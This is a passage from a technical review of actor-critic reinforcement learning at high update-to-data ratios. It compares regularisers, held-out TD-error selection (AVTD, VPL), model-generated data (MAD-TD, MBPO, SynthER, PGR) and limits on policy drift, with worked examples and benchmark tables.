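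*R2R2* regularises the features from which the critic learns. It builds on self-predictive learning, in which an encoder turns a state into a feature vector $z$ and a second network predicts the next state's features. Heavy reuse can make this encoder overfit too. *R2R2* discourages features that carry the same information by adding the penalty

$$\frac{1}{d(d-1)}\sum_{i\ne j}\left(\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{b=1}^{N}z_{b,i}\,z_{b,j}\right)^2$$

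for a batch of $N$ states with $d$ features each. Similar methods in computer vision first subtract each feature's mean. The researchers avoid this because the constant component of the features helps to represent how states follow one another. At a UTD ratio of 20, the penalty raised the overall score of TD7, a successor to TD3, by about 22%. The researchers also added self-predictive learning to SimbaV2, which improved on the original, and adding the penalty gave a further gain.

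Most of this evidence consists of returns, which do not show which part of the TD error gap these critics reduce. An exception is the work on TD-overfitting, which found lower held-out error in wider BRO critics. It is also hard to tell which components matter because, as Bai and colleagues note, many strong recent methods use the same combination of high UTD ratios, critic ensembles and layer normalisation.

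### A comparison of 64 agents

In *Overestimation, Overfitting, and Plasticity in Actor-Critic*, Nauman, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2024) tested remedies in combination to separate their individual effects. They started with SAC and sorted nine remedies into three groups by the problem each was meant to solve.

| Intended target | Remedies |
|---|---|
| Overestimation | Minimum of two critics, TOP, GPL |
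| Overfitting | Layer normalisation, spectral normalisation, weight decay |
| Plasticity loss | Resets, CReLU, SAM |

TOP and GPL adjust how far the target falls below the critics' average. TOP chooses the gap that has led to the highest returns, while GPL sets it from an estimate of the critic's error. Spectral normalisation limits how much a layer can amplify differences between inputs. CReLU keeps both the positive and negative parts of each activation. SAM looks for weights where small changes barely increase the loss.

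Each agent used at most one remedy from each group, which gives $4\times4\times4=64$ combinations. The researchers trained every combination on seven DeepMind Control tasks and seven Meta-World tasks, at 2 and 16 updates per step, with ten seeds, for a total of 17,920 runs. The table summarises the main results.

| Tasks | What helped most | What helped little or did harm |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Control, dog | Layer normalisation, with resets at the higher ratio | Remedies for overestimation made little difference once the agent had both |
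| DeepMind Control, other | Layer normalisation and resets | GPL |
| Meta-World | Spectral normalisation, and resets with weight decay at the higher ratio | Layer normalisation, minimum of two critics |

Resets were the most reliable remedy at 16 updates per step. Weight decay did little by itself but worked well with resets. On the dog tasks, gradients exploded even with fewer updates per step, which may explain why layer normalisation mattered so much there. With layer normalisation and resets, SAC nearly matched a leading model-based method after 4 million steps, whereas earlier SAC agents had generally failed on these tasks.

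Across both benchmarks, agents that overestimated more tended to get lower returns, and this was the strongest relationship the researchers found on tasks other than dog. But the remedies designed to reduce overestimation rarely helped, and they often lowered returns when the agent already had a remedy from another group. Layer and spectral normalisation reduced overestimation more than any of the remedies designed for it.

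A likely explanation is that overestimation often results from how the critic generalises. Taking the lower of two estimates lowers targets wherever the critics disagree, including where their average was correct. Normalisation changes how far an error at one action spreads to others. Reducing overestimation is therefore a reasonable aim, but subtracting from the target can be a poor way to do it. However, TOP worked well on DeepMind Control, and taking the minimum of two critics helped on that benchmark's locomotion tasks, though it did harm on Meta-World. On hopper-hop, the minimum lowered returns whatever else the researchers added.

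REDQ's results are compatible with this. Chen and colleagues found that taking the minimum over critics was essential at 20 updates per environment step, but their critics lacked normalisation, which is another way to limit overestimation.

Nauman and colleagues also measured overfitting, as the held-out TD error divided by the training TD error. Errors of 0.14 and 0.10 give a ratio of 1.4, and multiplying all the rewards by a constant leaves the ratio unchanged. The ratio was clearly higher at 16 updates per step, which supports the view that heavy reuse causes memorisation. But of all their measures, it had the least consistent relationship with returns, and on some tasks the relationship was reversed. A critic that fits both datasets poorly can also have the same ratio as an accurate one, since errors of 0.30 on both give a ratio of 1.

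Resets often changed the measures of overfitting and overestimation more than the remedies designed for those problems did, so a gain from resets is weak evidence that an agent had lost plasticity. ReDo re-initialises only dormant units. Outside the dog tasks, it reduced dormant units and overestimation but still did worse than full resets, so reviving dormant units accounts for only part of the benefit of resets.

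The results may not extend to agents that learn from images. With DrQ at one update per step, layer normalisation lowered the score on acrobot-swingup from 173 to 88. On hopper-hop, normalisation and resets together raised the score from 75 to 167. These tests used only three seeds per task.

### Choosing a regulariser during training

Since the best regulariser depends on the task, Li and colleagues proposed choosing it during training. Their method, AVTD (automatic model selection using validation TD error), trains several agents in parallel, each with its own actor, critic and regulariser. At each environment step:

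1. AVTD computes every critic's TD error on the held-out episodes.
2. With probability 0.9, it selects the agent with the lowest error. Otherwise it selects one at random.
3. The selected agent chooses the action, and the transition goes into a replay buffer that all the agents share.
4. Every agent updates its actor and critic from that buffer.

AVTD uses the same selection rule when it collects held-out episodes. The printed algorithm contradicts this rule by selecting the agent with the highest held-out error with probability 0.1 and a random agent otherwise. However, the text and the implementation details both give the rule above, and only that rule fits the method's purpose.

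The agents have to share a buffer because TD error grows with the rewards. Suppose agent A has barely learned to move and its values are around 1, while agent B runs well and its values are around 10. If A's TD errors are 10% of its values and B's are 5%, the squared errors are 0.01 for A and 0.25 for B. If each agent had its own data, AVTD would select A, the worse agent in both skill and relative accuracy. On shared data, both critics are fitted to the same rewards, although each still computes its own targets.

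However, sharing can leave an agent with too little of its own data. With five agents, one that never has the lowest error acts in only 2% of steps and otherwise learns passively. In the tandem experiments, passive agents' performance recovered substantially only when 10% to 20% of their training data was their own. An agent that falls behind early may therefore stay behind, even if its regulariser would have worked well with its own data.

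Li and colleagues tested AVTD with five regularisers on nine DeepMind Control tasks and four Gym tasks. They ranked the methods by return over the first 300,000 steps, on a scale from 1 (best) to 7 (worst).

| Method | Average rank |
|---|---|
| AVTD | 3.15 |
| Layer normalisation and weight decay | 3.60 |
| Layer normalisation | 3.62 |
| Weight decay | 3.81 |
| DroQ, dropout rate 0.01 | 4.23 |
| DroQ, dropout rate 0.03 | 4.63 |
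| Selection by the value gap between chosen and recorded actions | 4.96 |

AVTD's average rank is 0.45 better than that of the best single regulariser, and each average has a standard error of about 0.14, so the lead is probably real but modest. In average score, AVTD closed 30% of the gap between the best single regulariser and an oracle that used the best one for each task. On fish-swim, selecting by training error instead of held-out error favoured the agent that overfitted most, so the held-out data were essential there. In a separate test with five dropout rates on Gym, selecting agents at random did worse than AVTD, so the mixture of agents can't fully explain AVTD's results.

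On acrobot-swingup, AVTD selected a poor regulariser. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that held-out TD error is an incomplete guide and that another measure might avoid the failure.

The method also needs a lot of computation. At 9 updates per step, five agents make 45 critic updates for each environment step, and at 20 they make 100. Li and colleagues acknowledge the extra computation but do not measure it. Their comparison gives every method the same amount of experience, which is appropriate if data are scarce and computation is plentiful. If computation is limited, a single agent with layer normalisation and weight decay would rank less than half a place lower and need about a fifth of the updates.

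### Tuning pessimism on held-out data

Held-out error can also adjust a single setting within one agent, which is much cheaper. Validation Pessimism Learning (VPL), from Nauman, Ostaszewski and Cygan (2024), in *A Case for Validation Buffer in Pessimistic Actor-Critic*, tunes how cautious the critic's targets are. A general form of the pessimistic estimate is

$$Q^{\text{low}}(s,a)=Q^{\text{mean}}(s,a)-\beta\,Q^{\text{sd}}(s,a)$$

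where the last term is the standard deviation across the critics. If two critics estimate 10 and 14, the mean is 12 and the standard deviation is 2. Setting $\beta=1$ gives the usual minimum of 10, and $\beta=0$ gives the mean.

Too much pessimism accumulates through bootstrapping. Suppose the average of the two critics would otherwise be accurate, but they disagree by a standard deviation of 0.1 in every state. At $\beta=1$ and $\gamma=0.99$, each target subtracts 0.099, and over a long episode the values end up about 9.9 too low. The researchers also prove that a pessimistic critic can reach the true values only if the disagreement or $\beta$ falls to zero. In their experiments, the disagreement never reached zero.

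VPL sends a small random share of new transitions to a held-out buffer, and the actor and critics train only on the rest. After each critic update, it takes one gradient step on $\beta$ to reduce

$$\mathbb E_{\text{held-out}}\Big[\big(Q^{\text{mean}}(s,a)-r-\gamma\,Q^{\text{low}}(s',a')\big)^2\Big]$$

This omits SAC's entropy term. The step adjusts $\beta$ to move the target towards the estimate and leaves the critics unchanged, whereas ordinary TD learning moves the estimate towards the target. Suppose the estimate for a stored action is 11.9, the reward is 1, and the two critics value the next action at 10 and 14. The target matches the estimate at $\beta\approx0.5$, so if $\beta$ started at 1, VPL would reduce it.

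VPL uses held-out data because the critics have already been trained to match the targets on the training data. Their error on that data may be small at almost any level of pessimism, so it would provide little signal for adjusting $\beta$.

On ten DeepMind Control tasks and ten Meta-World tasks, with ten seeds each, VPL performed 48% better than the same SAC agent with a fixed minimum at 2 updates per step, and 27% better at 16, where both agents also used resets. It added less than 4% to the training time. It also had the lowest overfitting and value error of the methods tested, including TOP and GPL.

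Giving up some training data did little lasting harm. On four tasks, agents that set aside between 1/128 and 1/8 of their transitions without using them caught up with the ordinary agent within a million steps, but those that set aside half did not. Holding out about 3% of transitions was enough for most of the benefit. The lost data mattered more in runs of fewer than 250,000 steps.

VPL generally lowers $\beta$ during training, so much of its benefit may come from removing excess pessimism. That would reconcile its gains with the comparison of 64 agents, in which remedies for overestimation rarely helped. It also fits the earlier finding that taking the minimum of two critics did harm on Meta-World, where VPL was particularly effective. Comparing VPL with an agent that uses layer normalisation and $\beta=0$ would show how much the tuning adds.

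VPL also splits its data less strictly than AVTD, holding out single transitions instead of whole episodes. If it holds out 1/32 of them, the transitions just before and after a held-out one, which are nearly identical to it, are both in the training buffer 94% of the time. VPL's held-out error can therefore miss some memorisation that AVTD's would reveal.

### Old actions in the held-out data

AVTD and VPL both evaluate the critic on transitions from earlier policies, so neither tests whether the critic values the current policy's actions correctly. AVTD's newest held-out episode comes from policies close to the current one but has little influence. After 300 episodes, AVTD has about 27 held-out episodes, so the newest contributes less than 4% of the total.

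The current policy does affect the held-out error in one way, by choosing the next action in each target. If the critic suddenly overrates that action, the target rises above the estimate and the error increases. Training on similar transitions then raises the estimate too, so the error shrinks while both values are still too high. In the earlier two-state example, for instance, the stored transition had no TD error but the value error was 99.

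Selection by held-out error can therefore favour the wrong critic. Suppose one regulariser gives an error of 0.12 on held-out data and 0.34 on data from the current policy, while another gives 0.14 and 0.20. AVTD would choose the first, although the second has a much lower error on the current policy's data.

VPL relies on the related assumption that the critics' average value for stored actions is accurate. In the IJCAI 2025 version of the paper, Nauman, Ostaszewski and Cygan warn that this assumption may fail when the policy changes quickly or acts very randomly, because stored actions are then less informative about what the current policy does.

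## Adding data for the current policy and limiting policy drift

Two methods directly reduce the shift between the buffer and the current policy. One trains the critic on the current policy's actions, which the agent can either collect in the environment or simulate with a learned model of it. The other keeps the policy close to the actions the critic has already been trained on.

### Simulating the missing actions

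Voelcker and colleagues designed MAD-TD (model-augmented data for temporal difference learning) to correct the critic's values at the current policy's untried actions. It adds a learned model to TD3, and each critic update works as follows:

1. Draw a batch of 512 transitions from the buffer.
2. Pick 5% of them, about 26, and keep only their states.
3. Let the current policy choose a new action in each of those states.
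4. Use the model to predict the reward and the next state.
5. Train the critic on the 26 simulated transitions together with the rest of the batch.

A simulated transition and its target are

$$\big(s,\;\pi(s),\;\hat r,\;\hat s'\big),\qquad y=\hat r+\gamma\,Q_{\bar\theta}\big(\hat s',\pi(\hat s')\big)$$

where $\hat r$ and $\hat s'$ are the model's predictions. In the earlier illustration, the new policy would turn right at state A, but the buffer held only a left turn there. MAD-TD simulates the right turn, so that action now has a target of its own.

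By default, the algorithm updates the actor and critic eight times per environment step but the model only once, which made training more stable. The agent also plans with the model when it acts, simulating one step ahead for many candidate actions.

Theory does not guarantee that 5% is enough. In the earlier linear example, at least one in six draws had to be the corrective transition. At 5%, or one draw in 20, $w$ would still grow about 3.5-fold every 20 updates. But that example has a single weight, so each update on the old transition partly undoes the correction. A large network can adjust the two values more independently.

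### Results on the dog and humanoid tasks

Voelcker and colleagues focused on the dog and humanoid tasks, the hardest in the DeepMind Control Suite, with ten seeds each. They compared ratios of 1, 8 and 16 updates per step with planning switched off. As the ratio rose, returns on the dog tasks stagnated or fell without simulated data, but rose or held steady with 5% simulated data. Adding the simulated data also eliminated the critic's early overestimation. Raising the ratio still brought little benefit except on dog-run, so the simulated data mainly prevented heavy reuse from hurting returns.

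One test replaced the current policy's actions in the simulated transitions with random ones. Performance fell almost to the level of an agent with no simulated data, even though the share of simulated data and the UTD ratio of 8 stayed the same. This supports the idea that the critic needs data on the actions the policy would choose, not just more data. However, random actions may be further from the model's training data, which would make its predictions worse.

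The full method matched or beat both BRO and TD-MPC2, a model-based algorithm that plans several steps ahead. Its lead was clearest after a million steps with each action lasting two simulator steps, the setting in which the researchers developed it. With one simulator step per action, it fell behind an earlier algorithm only on dog-trot. On some simpler tasks it did worse than BRO, perhaps because its network is larger than those tasks need.

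Periodic resets barely improved MAD-TD on the hard tasks, whereas BRO did not perform reliably without them. MAD-TD also had lower regret, which is the average shortfall from the best return over all of training and includes the drop after each reset. Voelcker and colleagues conclude that wrong value estimates for untried actions are probably a major cause of failure at high UTD ratios. They found no evidence that a primacy bias affected MAD-TD. But without planning, resets could still improve MAD-TD on other DeepMind Control tasks, so simulated training data do not replace resets in every setting.

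### Whether a model generalises better than a critic

MAD-TD only makes sense if the model predicts the outcome of an untried action better than the critic predicts its value. Voelcker and colleagues give two reasons to expect this. First, the actor searches for actions with high predicted values and so finds ones the critic overestimates, but the model's errors do not depend on that search. Second, critics mostly diverge early in training, when data are scarce, and a slightly wrong but stable value is better at that stage than one that keeps growing.

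The first reason is only partly right. When the critic trains on simulated transitions, an overpredicted reward for an action raises the critic's value for it, and the actor moves towards that action. Training therefore steers the actor towards the model's errors indirectly. Tests with larger shares of simulated data fit this account. Most of the benefit came with the first 5%, larger shares helped only a little on some humanoid tasks, and high shares made performance worse. The researchers interpret the decline as the agent learning to exploit the model.

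These errors can also accumulate through bootstrapping, as small TD errors do. MAD-TD's model depends partly on the critic, because one term in the model's loss penalises differences between the critic's values for the predicted and real next states.

Regardless of the actor, the model also has the advantage of learning mainly from recorded rewards and next states, so its errors affect its own targets much less than a critic's do. A new transition can therefore correct the model directly, whereas the critic also needs an accurate value for the next state.

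The benefit depends on the quality of the model. Smaller models gave steadily worse performance. A model with 64 hidden units still helped a little, but with even smaller ones the agent did worse than with no simulated data. These results show that a good enough model helps, but they don't establish that models usually generalise better than critics. A more direct test of that would reset the simulator, try the current policy's actions, and compare targets built from the model's predictions with targets built from the real outcomes.

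### Longer rollouts and larger shares

*When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) introduced MBPO (model-based policy optimisation), which relies much more heavily on its model. MBPO trains an ensemble of networks to predict rewards and next states, then uses the current policy to simulate short sequences of steps, called rollouts, from stored states. SAC trains on a mixture of real and simulated transitions, with simulated ones typically making up 95% of each batch (243 of 256).

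Longer rollouts can correct a shift in the state distribution that MAD-TD's single steps cannot, because after the first step the simulated agent moves on from the stored state towards states that the current policy would visit. However, each prediction starts from the previous one, so errors compound. If each step had an independent 5% chance of a serious error, about 23% of five-step rollouts would contain at least one.

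Janner and colleagues used estimates of how well the model generalises to justify short simulated rollouts from the current policy. Their worst-case analysis had implied that real data from old policies are always preferable to such simulated data, but they considered this too pessimistic. Their algorithm, MBPO, learned from less data than earlier model-based methods and matched the final performance of the best model-free ones.

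*Double Horizon Model-Based Policy Optimization* (2025) tested the critic more directly. It froze the policy and model after 100,000 steps on five Gym tasks, then trained new critics with and without simulated rollouts. For each of 256 state-action pairs from the buffer, it computed the true value from 2,048 rollouts in the real environment. Critics trained with simulated rollouts were more accurate. Better exploration cannot explain the improvement because the policy was frozen. However, since the pairs came from the buffer, the test did not measure accuracy at the policy's new actions.

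The advantage does not carry over reliably to other tasks. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2024) found in *Stealing That Free Lunch* that MBPO with one-step rollouts consistently matched or beat SAC on six Gym tasks. On 15 DeepMind Control tasks, MBPO usually did worse than SAC and in several cases never improved on a random policy. On humanoid-stand, even a small share of simulated data severely reduced returns.

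Replacing the learned model with the simulator itself made every one-step prediction correct. MBPO could then learn on tasks where it had failed completely, but it still did not consistently beat SAC on four of the six tasks tested. Correct outcomes for the current policy's actions were therefore not enough. State shift may also have contributed to the poor results, because the rollouts still started from old states. Plasticity loss may have contributed too, because resetting the actor and critic helped on some tasks.

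In *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL* (2025), Barkley and Fridovich-Keil traced much of the original failure to two faults in the model. The model learned rewards and changes in state together without putting them on the same scale, so state errors dominated and its predicted rewards collapsed towards zero. Predicting the change in state instead of the next state also made its predictions less certain. Correcting both faults let MBPO beat SAC on five of the seven tasks where it had failed, and MBPO still performed well on Gym. Two MBPO variants that filter out uncertain predictions failed on humanoid-stand until the researchers made the same corrections.

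The collapsed rewards show why a small share of simulated data is safer. Suppose the true reward is always 0.8, the model always predicts 0, and the critic cannot distinguish real pairs from simulated ones. At a discount factor of 0.99, the correct value is 80. With 95% simulated data, the average reward in a batch is 0.04 and the critic's estimate settles near 4. With 5% simulated data, the average reward is 0.76 and the estimate settles near 76.

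### Imitating the buffer

Some methods generate extra data without using the current policy. In *Synthetic Experience Replay*, Lu, Ball and colleagues (2023) trained a diffusion model, which turns random noise into realistic samples, to imitate whole transitions from the buffer. Their method, SynthER, generates a million transitions for every 10,000 real ones and draws half of each batch from the generated data. With batches of 256 and 20 updates per step, this cuts the average number of draws per real transition from 5,120 to 2,560. SAC with SynthER matched or beat REDQ on most of six relatively easy tasks.

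Adding samples from a generative model of the buffer should mainly reduce memorisation. In offline tests on one Walker2d dataset, SynthER came close to the original performance with only 3% of the data. The added samples may not reduce the distribution shift, because a perfect imitation of the buffer has the same distribution as the buffer. With such an imitation, the density ratio of 20 in the earlier example would stay the same however many samples were generated. If the new policy's action were absent from the buffer, it would also be absent from the generated samples.

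Diffusion models copy the stored data imperfectly and can fill gaps between stored actions. Lu and colleagues found that SynthER's transitions were further from the stored data than transitions made by adding random noise, but closer to the simulator's true behaviour. SynthER may therefore help more when the policy moves to an action between two stored ones than when it moves beyond them.

Voelcker and colleagues ran SynthER's original code on the dog and humanoid tasks. SynthER beat a random policy only on humanoid-walk and humanoid-stand, and its Q-values diverged on every task where it failed to learn. MAD-TD did much better on these tasks. This supports the argument that extra data from the old distribution are not enough, but the two agents also differed in their critics, UTD ratios and state representations. Training MAD-TD's critic on simulated transitions that use the stored actions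 would better isolate the effect of using the current policy's actions.

*Prioritized Generative Replay* (Wang, Frans and colleagues, 2024) guides the diffusion model towards more useful transitions. The best version, PGR, favours transitions whose outcomes are hard to predict, measuring this "curiosity" by the error of a separate prediction network. The table shows average returns over five seeds.

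| Method | Quadruped-walk, 100,000 steps | Cheetah-run, 100,000 steps | Finger-turn_hard, 300,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 178 | 347 | 591 |
| MBPO | 506 | 450 | 631 |
| REDQ | 497 | 607 | 521 |
| SynthER | 727 | 729 | 554 |
| PGR with curiosity | 928 | 817 | 886 |

PGR's transitions were about as accurate as SynthER's, so its advantage came from which transitions it generated. But curiosity favours unfamiliar transitions, not the current policy's actions. Wang and colleagues attribute the improvement to less overfitting because the policy network had fewer dormant units. This evidence is indirect because dormant units were a poor warning sign in the earlier experiments on divergence. MBPO's score on quadruped-walk also conflicts with Barkley and Fridovich-Keil's results, where MBPO did no better than a random policy on that task, so its performance may depend heavily on the implementation.

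Wang and colleagues kept 128 real transitions in every batch and increased the number of generated ones. On quadruped-walk, PGR still learned well with 75% generated data, but both PGR and SynthER failed badly at 87.5%. A shortage of real transitions in each batch cannot explain the failures, though the larger batches may have contributed.

### Keeping the policy near stored actions

Constraints like those in offline learning can also limit drift while an agent collects new data. *Frictional Q-Learning* (Kim and Lee, 2026), named by analogy with static friction, builds on BCQ, which considers only actions that resemble stored ones. Kim and Lee assume that the critic's error grows slowly in directions along which the stored actions vary, and quickly at right angles to them.

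For a stored action with $d$ components, the algorithm computes $d-1$ directions orthogonal to it (five for Half-Cheetah). It treats the direction with the lowest critic value as an example of an unsupported action. A generative network learns to separate the features specific to stored actions from those they share with the unsupported examples. The network then proposes new actions using only the features specific to stored actions. The actor adjusts these proposals, and the agent takes the one with the highest critic value.

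However, an action at right angles to a stored one may still be supported by the data. If a robot with two joints has tried both $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ in the same state, the algorithm treats each as unsupported when it trains on the other. Kim and Lee acknowledge that their method does not guarantee the geometry it relies on. The method also learns to avoid actions with low critic values, whereas the most harmful errors are at actions the critic overrates. Choosing the lowest-valued direction still worked better than choosing one at random on four of five MuJoCo tasks.

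| Task | Frictional Q-learning | TD3 | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,371 | 3,372 | 2,548 |
| Half-Cheetah | 15,970 | 15,121 | 15,477 |
| Walker2d | 5,660 | 5,104 | 4,816 |
| Ant | 6,177 | 6,542 | 3,098 |
| Humanoid | 6,437 | 5,374 | 5,683 |

These are average final returns over five seeds. The leads on Half-Cheetah, Walker2d and Humanoid are about as large as the variation between seeds, so they are only modest evidence of an improvement over the best alternative. Returns also do not show whether the critic became more accurate. On fixed datasets, where new experience cannot correct mistakes, a version with an added imitation term matched IQL on Half-Cheetah and Hopper but was unstable on Walker2d.

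Kim, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *QF3*, limit how the critic can change the actor. QF3 trains a flow policy, which starts from random noise and follows a learned velocity in several steps to produce an action. During training, the algorithm mixes a stored action $a$ with noise $\epsilon$ to get $x=(1-\tau)\epsilon+\tau a$, where $\tau$ is between 0 and 1. The velocity $u=a-\epsilon$ would lead back to the stored action, while the policy predicts a velocity $v$. QF3 clips the difference in each component before it consults the critic:

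$$\hat a=a+(1-\tau)\,\operatorname{clip}(v-u,\,-\alpha,\,\alpha),\qquad L=-Q(s,\hat a)+\lambda\lVert v-u\rVert^2$$

The first term of the loss $L$ moves the policy towards higher values, and the second pulls it towards the stored action. Suppose a stored torque is 0.2, $\tau=0.6$ and $\alpha=0.5$. If $v-u$ is 0.3, the critic evaluates a torque of $0.2+0.4\times0.3=0.32$ and can influence the policy. If $v-u$ is 0.9, the critic evaluates a torque of 0.40, but its gradient for that component is zero, so only the pull towards the stored action remains.

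On MuJoCo's Humanoid task, learning collapsed without the clip, even at a tenth of the usual learning rate. After 500,000 steps, when the policy was already good, the clip with $\alpha=0.5$ still blocked the critic's gradient for 15% of action components on Ant and 18% on Humanoid. The clip does not restrict the next actions in the critic's targets, so it reduces the use of unseen actions only by slowing the policy's drift.

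### Safety and the speed of improvement

A limit on drift restricts good untried actions as well as overrated ones. If the best torque is 0.8, the stored torques are near −0.8, and the policy can move only 0.1 beyond its data in each round of data collection, it needs at least 16 rounds to reach 0.8. Online limits are less restrictive than offline ones because new actions enter the buffer and extend the range the policy can explore. How much online limits slow learning depends on how quickly new data arrive.

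With plentiful data, QF3's limit seems to have hurt performance little. In simulated training of a humanoid robot to follow speed commands, QF3 finished within about 4% of FastTD3, which uses the same critic and training recipe without the limit. The two also use different kinds of actor, so the comparison does not measure the limit's effect exactly.

The benefit was clearer when Kim and colleagues started from a policy that could already perform two robot-arm tasks. Without the clip, the policy's success rate fell sharply before recovering. The clip prevented that collapse, and the success rate rose from 91% to 95% on a task that involved putting bottles in a bin. The recovery without the clip suggests that new experience can correct bad updates, but a temporary collapse could still damage a real robot.

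Simulated data let the policy change more, but the safety of those changes depends on the model. Limiting policy drift does not require a model of the environment, though it may delay the discovery of better actions. A limit is probably the safer choice in a new environment that is hard to model and where failures are serious. If the model is accurate and the stored actions are poor, simulated data should allow faster improvement.

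### Collecting more fresh data

The simplest way to reduce the shift is to lower the UTD ratio, so that the agent collects more transitions per update. Unlike MAD-TD's one-step predictions, real transitions cover the current policy's states as well as its actions, and they contain no model error. The drawback is that the same number of updates requires more experience. A million updates take 125,000 environment steps at a ratio of 8, a million at a ratio of 1, and four million at a ratio of 0.25. At the pace of the four-legged robot that learned to walk in about two hours, those steps would take roughly 1.6, 12.5 and 50 hours.

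On-policy training takes this furthest by discarding old data. When Kim and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to follow a dance motion, FPO++, an on-policy algorithm for flow policies, needed about ten times as many environment steps as QF3. The algorithms differ in other ways, so fresh data may not explain the whole gap.

Lowering the ratio may also have little effect at first if the buffer is large. With uniform sampling from a buffer of a million transitions, the current policy would have to collect 50,000 transitions before its data made up 5% of the average batch. MAD-TD fills that share of every batch with simulated data from the current policy, even just after the policy has changed.
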